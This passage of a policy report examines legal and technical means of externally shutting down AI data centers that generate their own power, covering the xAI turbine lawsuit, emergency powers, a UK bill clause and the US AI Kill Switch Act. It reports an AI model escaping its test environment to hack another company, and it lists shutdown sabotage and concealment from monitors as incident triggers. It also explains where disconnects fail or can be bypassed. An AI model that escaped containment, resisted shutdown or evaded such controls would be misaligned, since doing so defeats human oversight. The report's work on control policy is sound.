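| Tax-incentive contract | A state or local development agency | Before the company receives the benefit | Usually yes, if the company agrees | At renewal or renegotiation |

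The interconnection agreement is the most natural place to require electrical equipment. Many utilities already require a customer with its own generators to install a lockable switch that utility workers can reach, so that the generators can't energize a line under repair. That switch separates the generators from the grid but leaves them connected to the computers. Requiring the customer to move it, or to add another deeper in the site, would be a familiar kind of demand, but the utility would need a new legal reason for it. Even in Texas, where Senate Bill 6 lets the state commission set conditions on deals between existing power plants and new data centers, the conditions have to protect the grid. Inside Climate News also notes that this provision excludes plants that joined the grid together with their customer and plants that the customer mostly owns.

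Almost every large gas-powered campus needs an air permit, whether or not it is connected to the grid. Solar panels and batteries don't need one. Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes its own plan for meeting air standards, which must be at least as strict as the federal template. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, points out in a court brief that the plan becomes federally enforceable once the EPA approves it. An air agency can refuse a permit or limit how many hours a turbine runs. The Act also lets the EPA respond to emergencies by going to court, or issuing its own short-term order, to stop pollution that poses an imminent danger to public health. This is probably the most direct shutdown power that any American official now has over on-site turbines. But it covers only pollution, and a turbine's emissions don't depend on whether the AI model it powers is dangerous. An agency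 that wrote an AI disconnect into an air permit would invite a lawsuit and probably lose.

Rules on gas supply provide limited control over such a campus. Regulators who approve a new pipeline examine its route, its safety and the need for it. A campus beside an existing pipeline may need only a short private spur, with little official review. The pipeline company could cut off the gas by closing a valve, but the pipeline's approval gives no one the authority to order this because of an AI system.

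Siting boards look more promising, because statutes often require them to weigh the public interest. A board could argue that a campus that no outsider can turn off is a danger to the public. The developer would answer that the statute covers the effects of the power plant, such as noise and damage to the landscape, not the uses of its electricity. The developer's argument seems stronger under most existing statutes. A legislature could settle the matter by adding a sentence that allows the board to require a disconnect at any plant that mainly serves large-scale computing. This would be a much smaller step than creating a new agency, but it would not reach states without a siting board or plants too small to need a certificate.

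Cities and counties are similarly limited in zoning, where conditions must relate to a project's effect on its surroundings. A development agreement gives them more freedom because it is negotiated, and a developer in a hurry for water and roads might accept a term the city couldn't have imposed. City officials would be poorly placed to judge when an AI system had become dangerous, so the agreement would have to give someone else, such as a state or federal official, the power to trigger a shutdown. Many local building codes also let the building official order utility service disconnected in an emergency to remove an immediate hazard to life or property. Those codes were written with fires and faulty wiring in mind, and it is untested whether they cover a private turbine or a hazard created by software.

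A shutdown requirement faces the fewest legal limits in a tax contract, because a company that dislikes the terms can decline the tax break. The savings could still persuade a company to accept. If a state waives a 6% sales tax on $10 billion of chips and other equipment, the company saves $600 million. But the usual remedy for breaking such a contract is repayment, so a company could repay the benefit and keep its computers running unless the contract also gave an official the right to operate the switch. The requirement also wouldn't apply to companies that never ask for a tax break.

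### xAI's turbines at Memphis and Southaven

All these approvals work best before construction, when the developer still needs permission. xAI started turbines for its campuses around Memphis before it had a permit. The computers of its second campus, Colossus 2, are in Memphis, Tennessee, but the turbines that power them are a short distance away in Southaven, Mississippi.

The Southaven dispute centers on an air permit. In a complaint filed in April 2026, the NAACP (2026), a civil rights organization, alleged that xAI and a subsidiary had installed and started 27 turbines without one between August and December 2025. Mississippi's environmental agency considered the turbines exempt because they were "mobile" and would stay for less than a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*. The turbines sit on trailers, but the plaintiffs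 point out that each one weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The Mississippi Free Press (2026) reported that the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines at the site on 10 March 2026, seven months after the first turbines arrived. The NAACP (2026) and two other groups appealed that permit in April. Five days later the NAACP filed its federal lawsuit over the turbines already running without a permit. xAI kept adding temporary turbines and had 57 by June, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

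The plaintiffs want a court order to stop the unpermitted turbines, along with better pollution controls and penalties for each day of violation, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. The penalties alone might not deter a company like xAI. At the maximum of $124,400 a day, one violation a day for the 455 days between 1 August 2025 and 30 October 2026 comes to about $57 million. A court could count several violations per day and reach a higher figure, but a large AI campus costs billions of dollars, and a company might accept a $57 million penalty to start a year early.

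A court order to stop the turbines would be the closest thing in American law so far to an outside party cutting the power of a self-powered AI campus. The NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can issue before trial. The plaintiffs' lawyers complained in Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* that xAI had responded to their warnings by installing six more turbines.

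The federal government sided with xAI in June, when the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case. The department accused the NAACP of "seeking to shut off the power supply" for AI that supports military operations, and argued that private plaintiffs can't enforce the Clean Air Act over the government's objection. Mississippi's governor and the Defense Department's chief AI officer also asked for dismissal, and the head of the EPA added his support in July, according to Kanu and Wittenberg's *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (2026). The legal scholar James W. Coleman (2026) sees the motion as a sign that security claims are changing how energy projects get permits.

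On 19 October the court allowed the government to join the case but rejected its attempt to dismiss it, finding no plausible reading of the Act that would let the government dismiss a citizen's suit on its own (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). On 30 October the judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case and held that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). That removes one of xAI's main defenses, but the court has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

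After the plant had operated for more than a year and the case had spent six months in court, the court had decided only that the case could go ahead. It appears not to have ruled on the preliminary injunction by the end of October. Meanwhile, the plant had grown. Earthjustice estimated its potential nitrogen oxide emissions at 1,700 tons a year for the original 27 turbines, and at more than 5,000 tons by October. Across the border in Memphis, opponents of xAI's earlier turbines had no more success. The county's air pollution board dismissed their appeal as moot in December 2025, according to *Wiki/Primary documents*, an unsigned online chronology.

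When the danger is plain, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. But the order would still depend on xAI's own staff to switch off the turbines, since nobody outside the company appears to have a switch.

Mississippi could have tried to attach a disconnect condition to the March 2026 permit. The condition would have come late, rested on an air-quality law, and covered the 41 permanent turbines but not the trailer-mounted ones already running. At the first Memphis campus, the utility could have asked for a switch upstream of the computers as part of the agreement for the 150 MW grid connection, if state law had given it a reason to. Including the requirement in a local incentive or land deal would have been legally easier, if the company had accepted it.

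The turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi, and the data center is in Tennessee, so each state regulates only part of the site. A Mississippi order to stop the turbines would not shut off any batteries, generators or grid supply the data center has in Tennessee. Tennessee has no authority over the turbines, but a switch at the computers, required under Tennessee law, would work wherever the electricity came from. The arrangement would also fail New Hampshire's test for an off-grid provider, because the supply crosses a state line.

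### The case for a dedicated license

Each existing approval depends on a matter such as exhaust gases or grid reliability, not on the risk that a disconnect is meant to address. A legislature could instead require a license to operate any computing site above a certain size, whatever its source of power, and make an external disconnect a condition of the license.

The statute creating such a license could name loss of control as a purpose, so a company could no longer argue that the regulator had exceeded its authority. It could also name a trigger-holder with the expertise to judge an AI emergency, and give existing campuses a deadline to install the equipment, though their owners might sue over the cost. Nuclear power offers a partial model. An American reactor can't run without a federal license, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a licensee to shut it down. The commission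 could already use that power on a campus with its own reactor, but only for reasons of nuclear safety and security.

The xAI dispute suggests how to draft a license for these sites. A definition based on the computers would be harder to avoid than one based on the generators. Putting a turbine on a trailer was enough to persuade Mississippi that the turbine needed no permit. The license would also need a fast remedy against anyone who operates without it. Otherwise a company could run for a year during the legal dispute, as xAI did.

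The main objection is that developers would build elsewhere, which is a serious concern if only one state requires a license. Developers choose on-site gas largely because it lets them start sooner, and New Hampshire and West Virginia have already changed their laws to attract such projects. A company considering Memphis could put the computers as well as the turbines in Mississippi. Most of the on-site capacity that developers have announced has not been built yet, so they can still move those projects.

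A national license would be harder to escape. A company could still go abroad, but it would have to find a country with enough gas, land and chips, and a government it trusted not to impose a similar rule. A campus that is already running can't easily move, because its buildings, cooling systems and fiber connections are fixed in place, even if its turbines may be mobile. Congress could also apply the license to American companies' sites overseas, although American officials would then need the host country's help to operate a switch there.

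The number of developers who would leave depends on how much the license delayed them. A two-year wait would cancel the advantage that led them to build their own power plants. A license with published technical requirements and a fixed decision deadline would give them much less reason to move, because they could order the switchgear along with the turbines. The DATA Act would complicate a federal license issued by FERC or the Department of Energy, since islanded suppliers could claim the Act's exemption. Congress could avoid that dispute by placing the duty on whoever operates the computers and having a different agency issue the license.

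## What shutdown powers over AI facilities exist or have been proposed?

No American law appears to expressly authorize an official to order a data center to stop computing because of what its AI systems are doing. Governments have older emergency powers, written for wars, fuel shortages and foreign threats. A few could plausibly support such an order, but none requires a company to install the equipment to carry it out. Proposals in the British Parliament and the US Congress would create a shutdown power for AI, and the British one also deals with equipment.

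### Emergency powers over electricity

The federal government's main emergency power over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Secretary of Energy order power plants to run or connect in an emergency caused by a jump in demand, a shortage or "other causes". Its text includes nothing about shutting down a plant or cutting off a customer.

During Winter Storm Fern in late January 2026, the Department of Energy issued orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act that let ERCOT, PJM and the utility Duke Energy direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators as one of the last steps before blackouts. The department estimated that the country had more than 35 GW of unused backup capacity. Section 202(c) also shields companies that break pollution limits while obeying an order, so air permits were less of an obstacle than they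 are under Texas Senate Bill 6. As under the Texas law, a data center that obeyed could keep its computers running throughout.

The section might still reach some on-site plants indirectly. If a campus is connected to the grid, the Secretary could order its turbines to send their output to the public grid, and the campus would then have to find other power or switch off servers. Such an order would require a real electricity emergency, or a court willing to read "other causes" broadly. The operator could respond by starting its diesel generators. At a campus with no grid connection, the order would have no effect until someone built a line to the site.

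Congress added another power, section 215A, in 2015. The President can declare a grid security emergency when a cyberattack, among other things, threatens critical electric infrastructure, and the Secretary can then order emergency measures for 15 days at a time. An attack on the grid by an AI system could meet that test. The Secretary can issue orders to users of the infrastructure as well as its owners. Those users might include a data center on the high-voltage network, but not a campus with no connection to it. No President appears to have declared such an emergency, so the limits of the power are unknown.

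### Powers over companies, property and networks

The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies more widely. It lets the President put defense orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can forbid a company to use a facility for a particular purpose. In theory, that comes close to an order to stop computing, wherever the facility gets its electricity. If a company obeys, the Act also protects it from liability to its customers.

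Congress designed the Act to increase production, however, and a company ordered to switch off its chips would argue that the power to "allocate" does not cover such an order. Presidents have seldom used the allocation power in recent decades, so there are few precedents. The maximum fine for willful disobedience is $10,000, which is negligible for a large AI company, though the possible year in prison might deter its executives. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it.

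The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the government block or restrict the use of property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The President must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. The Act might cover a data center campus with a foreign sovereign fund among its investors, but it would not cover a wholly American campus running an American model for American customers.

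Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which often comes up in debates about an "internet kill switch", lets the President close any facility for wire communication in a war or under threat of war. The government might argue that this covers a data center's fiber links. Closing those links would leave the chips and turbines running but cut an AI system off from the outside world, which could be enough in some emergencies.

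A state governor may be able to shut down a site more directly. The governor of Texas can commandeer private property to cope with a disaster, with compensation for the owner, and the state's definition of a disaster includes a cybersecurity event. If an AI system at the Abilene campus were attacking hospital networks, the governor could declare a disaster and send state police to take over the site. The police would probably have the legal right to shut off both the turbines and the grid supply, but they would need someone who knew which breakers to open and how to keep the batteries from powering the site. No governor appears to have tried this at a data center.

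A court injunction can also cover every source of power, but only after someone sues and shows a legal right at stake and harm that money could not repair. The NAACP's case against xAI rests on the Clean Air Act. A plaintiff worried about loss of control over AI has no equivalent statute and would have to rely on a broad doctrine such as public nuisance.

### How export controls shut off two Anthropic models

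In June 2026 the federal government cut off users' access to leading AI models without cutting power to any facility. The Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new models from the AI company Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government was worried about the hacking abilities of the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, calls this an awkward use of an export law to shut the systems down.

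That month, the British MP Victoria Collins told the House of Commons that the order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 2026). American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic probably withdrew the models from everyone because a company that serves the public over the internet can't easily check every user's nationality.

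The method was fast, and it would have worked just as well on a model running at a grid-independent campus because it regulated access to the model. But it depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and the company kept its copies of the model. Export controls are suited to keeping a dangerous tool away from foreign hackers. They would do much less about a model acting on its own inside its developer's computers, because an American company that runs a model for itself exports nothing.

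### New clause 12 to the British cyber security bill

The most detailed proposal for shutting down data centers is new clause 12 to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward. The bill updates the security rules for essential networks and extends them to data centers. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) lists eleven other MPs who had signed the clause by 3 June 2026: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent.

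Under the clause, ministers could make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system that a data center uses or deploys. The clause says that regulations "may" confer these powers, so the powers would not exist if a government chose not to make the regulations.

The Secretary could give a direction only in an "AI security or operational emergency". This requires reasonable grounds to believe three things:

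- something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant network or information system;
- an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise, whether or not it acted autonomously;
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one with a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, severe and large-scale harm to human life, or a significant loss of national security, defense or intelligence capability.

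This test would not cover an AI system that helped a terrorist design a pathogen unless a network had also been compromised. Under the clause, an AI system is also "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. A model still in training, or one reserved for a company's own researchers, would apparently fall outside the clause even if it broke into a power company's network.

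If ministers did make the regulations, they would have to impose duties on data centers that train, deploy or run AI systems. Operators would have to install the "technical infrastructure" needed to comply with a shutdown, provide a secure communication channel for the Secretary, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, a legal rule rather than a lockout device would prevent them from restarting until they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

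The clause therefore covers the signal path, who can trigger the shutdown, and the legal duty that an external disconnect needs, but it does not specify the type of switch. It never mentions electricity, and "technical infrastructure" could mean a breaker just upstream of the servers or software that halts their work. The clause also does not depend on a grid connection, so the regulations could require a switch that also cuts off on-site turbines and batteries.

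An operator that failed to meet these duties would commit an offense. If officials reasonably believed that an operator was committing the offense, had committed it or might be about to, they could close the premises, turn off systems or take any other action necessary to control the risk. British officials could therefore have the right to switch off the machines without relying on the operator's staff, but they would still need someone with the technical knowledge to do it.

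Several provisions guard against misuse by the government. The Secretary would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving a direction and try to arrange a debate in each House. If officials used the step-in powers, they would have to give the operator written reasons and tell it that it could apply to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation. Sobel told MPs that any operator served with a direction would immediately have the right to apply, but the text grants it only when officials use the step-in powers. An operator that received an ordinary shutdown direction could still seek judicial review, in which judges mainly consider whether a minister acted lawfully.

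The Secretary would also have to publish guidance on how licensing and planning authorities could use their existing powers to help, and those authorities would have to consider it. A planning authority might then require a disconnect before approving a new campus. American permits can rarely include such a condition. Ministers would also report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, including systems that could escape human oversight.

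### The minister's reply

The Commons debated the clause on 16 June 2026. Sobel argued that it would need only a small upfront investment at a handful of data centers, some of which already had the infrastructure, but gave no figures. Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, said the country must be able to switch off dangerous AI systems but currently could not.

British ministers may already have more power than Ward suggested. Sobel cited the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 as a precedent. It lets ministers make emergency regulations to requisition property or prohibit activities when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security and ordinary law would be too slow. The regulations lapse within about a week unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. They could probably cover a data center that generates its own power, but no government appears to have used this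 part of the Act. New clause 12 would add preparation, so that equipment and trained staff were in place before an emergency.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister replying for the government, said that the bill already contained a suitable backstop. The Secretary of State could give directions to a regulated company if a compromise of its network, or the threat of one, created a national security risk. His example, as recorded in Hansard, was an instruction "to cease using and isolate an AI model".

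This power is easier to trigger than the one in new clause 12, since a threat is enough and the risk does not have to be catastrophic. But it covers only companies that the bill regulates, and members of the House of Lords later proposed an amendment to test whether these include suppliers of generative AI. Narayan did not describe any drills or dedicated channel. An instruction to isolate a model also works only if the operator still has enough control over its own systems to carry it out.

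Sobel had already said he would not push new clause 12 to a vote, and the Commons never decided on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that MPs voted on three other amendments that day.

### The version in the House of Lords

The bill moved to the House of Lords, where the first print, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, is dated 17 June. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the last-resort clause there with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. Their text appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which runs to 26 August.

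The Lords version places the duties on AI providers as well as data center operators. An AI provider is anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale. If one company owned a British site and another ran the model there, as with Crusoe and OpenAI at Abilene, both would need equipment, a secure channel and drills. Either could be prosecuted for failing to comply, with a prison sentence of up to two years.

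The new wording also narrows the gap for unreleased models. An emergency could arise from any AI system "operating from data centres", so a model in training would count if it compromised a network. But the power to stop an individual AI system still applies only to systems deployed on a substantial scale, so the Secretary would have to shut down the whole data center to stop an unreleased model. The added penalties changed the numbering, so the duty to tell companies about the High Court now mistakenly refers to the subsection on prison terms instead of the one on step-in powers.

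Clement-Jones also proposed a separate clause for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. It would let the institute set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect those systems, and require a provider to suspend one that failed to meet the standards. That power would apply only where the system's capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential services. The clause applies to individual models and includes no duty to install shutdown equipment.

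The peers' campaign drew press attention in September. The headline *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reflects one objection, that Britain would still depend on foreign technology. That dependence would also limit the shutdown power, because many of the models that British people use run in other countries, where a Secretary of State can't send officials to turn off servers.

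The last-resort clause would follow Clause 29, and UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) starts at Clause 37, so the Lords committee had apparently moved past that point in the bill by early September. Peers do not vote in Grand Committee, so the clause's supporters could not have added it to the bill there against the government's wishes and would have to bring it back at a later stage.

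The government proposed its own amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment aims to help understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and detailed rules and an industry consultation will follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Neither article mentions a power to shut down a data center. The bill was still before Parliament in late October.

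### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, concerns models and contains nothing about electricity supply. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Roll Call reported that, a week earlier, an OpenAI model had broken out of its testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

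The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The company behind it must also offer the system to others, for instance as an online service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that had trained an enormous model but sold nothing would therefore fall outside the bill at first. The Department of Homeland Security might be able to close that gap, because it would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

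Each covered company would have to be able to stop its system from answering requests, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. The department would set the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency. It would consider starting with milder steps, such as slowing the system or reducing its computing power. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

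The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after deciding, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of the following would qualify:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
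- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last item is very broad. A customer-service program that briefly pursued the wrong goal might technically qualify, although the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate. But the list covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". That limit might exclude the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test, even though the sponsors presented the bill as an answer to it. The government could argue that the test ended when the model escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the model was still undergoing structured testing, which the bill does not define.

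The bill fits the Anthropic case even less well. Commerce acted because of what the models could do, whereas the bill's emergency power requires an incident that has already occurred. For a model that is dangerous but has not yet caused an incident, officials would probably have to use export law again. Ted Lieu's office, however, says the bill addresses the problems behind both cases.

A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and operating records, and notify affected users. The department would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would be considered denied. The company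 could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

Disobeying an order could cost a company $20 million a day, and other violations could cost $2 million a day. The higher figure is about 160 times the maximum daily penalty for one violation in the xAI pollution case. For a company that barely met the bill's revenue threshold, the penalties for 25 days of disobedience would equal a year's revenue from its model.

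The bill attaches its duties to the AI model, so they apply whether the model runs on grid power or private turbines. A campus developer that only rents space and electricity to an AI company would apparently have no duties. The AI company alone would have the means to shut the model down, and Homeland Security could only order it to do so. If the company lost control of its systems, the bill would give nobody else a way to cut the power.

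Several AI policy groups support the bill, but it has not become law. In August, Lieu said that further hacks by AI agents made it more urgent to pass the bill before the end of the year (Ted Lieu's office, *AI Kill Switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current House session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Where the idea came from

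Writers on AI safety proposed emergency shutdown systems several years before these bills. In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil recommended an international consortium that would oversee the most advanced AI development, maintain a "kill switch" to halt the training or use of AI models in an emergency, and practice with shutdown drills. New clause 12 similarly requires regular exercises. Miotti founded ControlAI, a campaign group that supports the AI Kill Switch Act.

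The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. Its *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Peter Barnett and colleagues, describes what a coordinated halt would require. Governments would need to track advanced chips and gather them in a limited number of registered data centers that inspectors could monitor. An external disconnect would also depend on these measures, because officials have to know about a site before they can install a switch there.

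More recently, some AI safety writers have looked at energy supply as a means of control. A government could require a large data center to disclose who uses its chips, which work it can safely interrupt, and whether its own generators could keep it running despite a curtailment order. Outside inspectors could check the answers before the site received power. Countries already attach other conditions to data center connections. Ireland, for example, requires new data centers to provide generating capacity, which helps its grid but may make the sites harder to cut off.

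There is a precedent for emergency power cuts aimed at computing. In January 2022, Kazakhstan's grid operator cut off cryptocurrency miners during a power shortage. It could do this because the miners used the public grid, so supporters of energy controls have to decide whether requirements to curtail power use should also cover sites that use private generation.

A law could impose such a duty by requiring a campus to reduce its total computing load on command, not just its draw from the grid. It could also require a large private power plant to pass a safety review before construction, or give officials authority over the gas supply. A limit on total load would be the simplest to apply at a site with both grid power and its own turbines, because switching to the turbines would no longer count as compliance. A legislature concerned about AI, rather than grid operators, would have to demand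 such a limit.

### Comparing the powers

"No equipment duty" in this table means that the law or proposal does not require a site to install anything for a shutdown.

| Power and status | Trigger | Trigger-holder | Target | Equipment | On-site generation | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c): in force | Electricity emergency | Secretary of Energy | Power plants, utilities and grid operators | No equipment duty | Can require it to run, not to stop | Rehearing, then a federal appeals court |
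| Defense Production Act: needs periodic renewal | National defense need | President, through federal departments | Companies and facilities | No equipment duty | Possibly covered, untested | Courts |
| Emergency economic powers: in force | Foreign threat and a declared emergency | President | Property with a foreign interest | No equipment duty | Covered only with a foreign interest | Courts |
| Communications Act, section 706: in force | War or threat of war | President | Wire communication facilities | No equipment duty | Keeps running | Courts |
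| Export controls: in force | Security or foreign policy concern | Commerce Department | Access to models | No equipment duty | Makes no difference | Limited court review |
| Texas disaster powers: in force | Declared disaster | Governor | Private property | No equipment duty | Probably covered, untested | Courts, with compensation |
| Court injunction: available | Legal claim and irreparable harm | Judge | Parties to the case | No general equipment duty | Covered if the order names it | Appeal |
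| UK Civil Contingencies Act: in force | Emergency that ordinary law can't handle in time | Ministers | Property and activities | No standing equipment duty | Probably covered, untested | Parliament and courts |
| UK direction power: in the bill | National security risk from a network compromise or threat | Secretary of State | Regulated companies | No drills or dedicated channel described | Could cover computing on any power source | Courts |
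| UK new clause 12: not put to a vote | AI-related compromise with catastrophic risk | Secretary of State | Data centers and widely available AI systems | Shutdown infrastructure, secure channel, drills | Could be covered by regulations | Parliament; High Court for step-in powers |
| UK Lords version: proposed | As above, including unreleased models | Secretary of State | Data centers and widely deployed AI systems | Same duties, extended to AI providers | Could be covered by regulations | As above, with a drafting error |
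| US AI Kill Switch Act: introduced | Covered incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | Companies with large commercial models | Company's own means of shutting down the model | Model covered on any power source; no power switch | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court |

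## How would an outside disconnect work at a self-powered site?

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a 2026 Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, argues that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how anyone would do it.

Barnett and colleagues consider the shutdown itself fairly straightforward technically, provided the AI system runs only in data centers. For decades, utilities, factories and fire services have used switches like those it would require, which supports this view. A self-powered campus is harder to shut down than most sites because it has many sources of electricity and its controls restore power automatically after a failure.

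### Where to cut the power

The table compares six places to cut the power. The times are typical for this kind of equipment, not measurements from an AI campus.

| Where to cut | What stops | How fast | What keeps running | How easily reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid tie | Supply from the grid | Under 0.1 seconds | All computing that on-site power can carry | In minutes, when the utility recloses the breaker |
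| Generator breakers | Supply from the turbines | Under 0.1 seconds | Computing on batteries, diesels or the grid | In minutes, if the turbines are still spinning |
| Fuel valve | The turbines | About a second at the turbine; possibly minutes at the site boundary, while gas remains in the pipe | Computing on batteries, diesels or the grid | In ten minutes or more, because the turbines have to restart |
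| Main switchgear | Everything it feeds, including cooling | Under 0.1 seconds | Computers on UPS batteries, and any diesels connected farther downstream | In minutes |
| UPS output | Computers behind that UPS | Under 0.1 seconds | Turbines, cooling and safety systems | Power in minutes, though restarting the servers may take hours |
| Individual hall, below its UPS | Computers in that hall | Under 0.1 seconds | The other halls, cooling and safety systems | Power in minutes, though restarting the servers may take hours |

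A large plant may have only one gas pipe, which makes the fuel valve an attractive shutoff point. But the batteries would still supply power after the valve closed, and at Meta's planned Bowling Green plant they could carry almost the full load for two hours. Some turbines can also switch to liquid fuel from a tank on site.

Cutting power at the main switchgear stops the turbines, the large batteries and the grid from feeding the computers, but the UPS keeps them running, usually for minutes. Larger storage systems can sometimes replace separate backup generators, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). A campus built that way might keep hours of energy downstream of its main switchgear, so its computers could run much longer after the cut.

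The UPS output is therefore the best place for the switch at most sites, but a disconnect there needs many breakers. A campus with 240 MW of computers and one centralized UPS for every 2 to 5 MW has 48 to 120 UPSs. Each also has a bypass, which carries power around the UPS during repairs, and the disconnect has to open that too.

This approach fails at sites that put the batteries in the racks. At 3 to 4 kilowatts per unit, the same campus would have 60,000 to 80,000 small battery units, too many to fit with individual external switches. The practical choice is to cut the supply to each hall and wait a few minutes for the rack batteries to run down.

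### Why the disconnect has to cover every source

Utilities faced a similar problem when customers began installing solar panels and generators. Most local power lines in North America had a single source, so opening one breaker cut power to the whole line. Customers' equipment could keep the line live after the utility opened its breaker.

Utilities often disconnect generators remotely using direct transfer trip, in which the opening of one breaker sends a command that opens another at the generator. *Direct Transfer Trip With Distributed Energy Resources, and Alternatives* (2025), by Michael Ropp, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, gives an example of how this method can fail. The scheme links two breakers, but someone opens a different breaker farther upstream, so the generator receives no command to disconnect.

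An incomplete disconnect could fail at an AI campus in much the same way. Suppose ten 36 MW turbines supply a site and the disconnect reaches only nine. The last turbine can't carry the whole load, so it may shut down automatically to avoid damage. But an off-grid site needs controls that can switch off some of its load when it loses generation. If those controls work quickly enough, the last turbine could keep 36 MW of equipment running, enough for 18,000 AI chips at an assumed 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling.

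Switches next to the computers also cover power sources that the operator adds later. When xAI went from 27 turbines to 57 at Southaven, a disconnect on the original generator breakers would have missed the 30 new ones, but switches at the UPS outputs would still have cut power to the computers. The operator could bypass those switches by running a new cable into a hall, so someone has to inspect the wiring after any large change.

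### Lockout

Power systems contain a lot of equipment that restores supply automatically. In Virginia, Dominion Energy and Siemens engineers helped build a system that could disconnect two solar farms from the grid by cellular signal. Fix, Petti and colleagues report in *New Intelligent Direct Transfer Trip Over Cellular Communication* that the system also reconnects the farms automatically once conditions have been normal for one minute. This keeps a solar farm from losing income while it waits for a technician. If officials shut down a campus because of a dangerous AI system, the same feature could restart the site a minute after the stop signal ended.

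A lockout keeps equipment from being switched back on after a shutdown. Utilities commonly use a lockout relay, which opens a breaker and holds it open until someone resets the relay by hand. The relay manufacturer SEL describes a related arrangement for a generating plant, in which a data link trips the generators and keeps them offline during a fault on the local line. Under American workplace-safety rules, each worker puts a personal padlock on a machine's power switch before repairing the machine, and normally only that worker may remove the padlock.

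An external disconnect could combine the two, with the relay holding the breakers open from the start and technicians later pulling the breakers out of their cabinets and padlocking them. The trigger-holder, rather than the campus operator, would have to keep the keys, because a relay that any employee can reset prevents automatic restart but doesn't stop the company from deliberately restoring power.

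The lockout matters because a power cut doesn't erase an AI model, whose weights remain on the site's disks. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) accepts that an out-of-control system may survive in a contained state, as long as it can no longer operate freely. An external disconnect can impose that limit at one site, but only while the power stays off.

### Emergency switches that already exist

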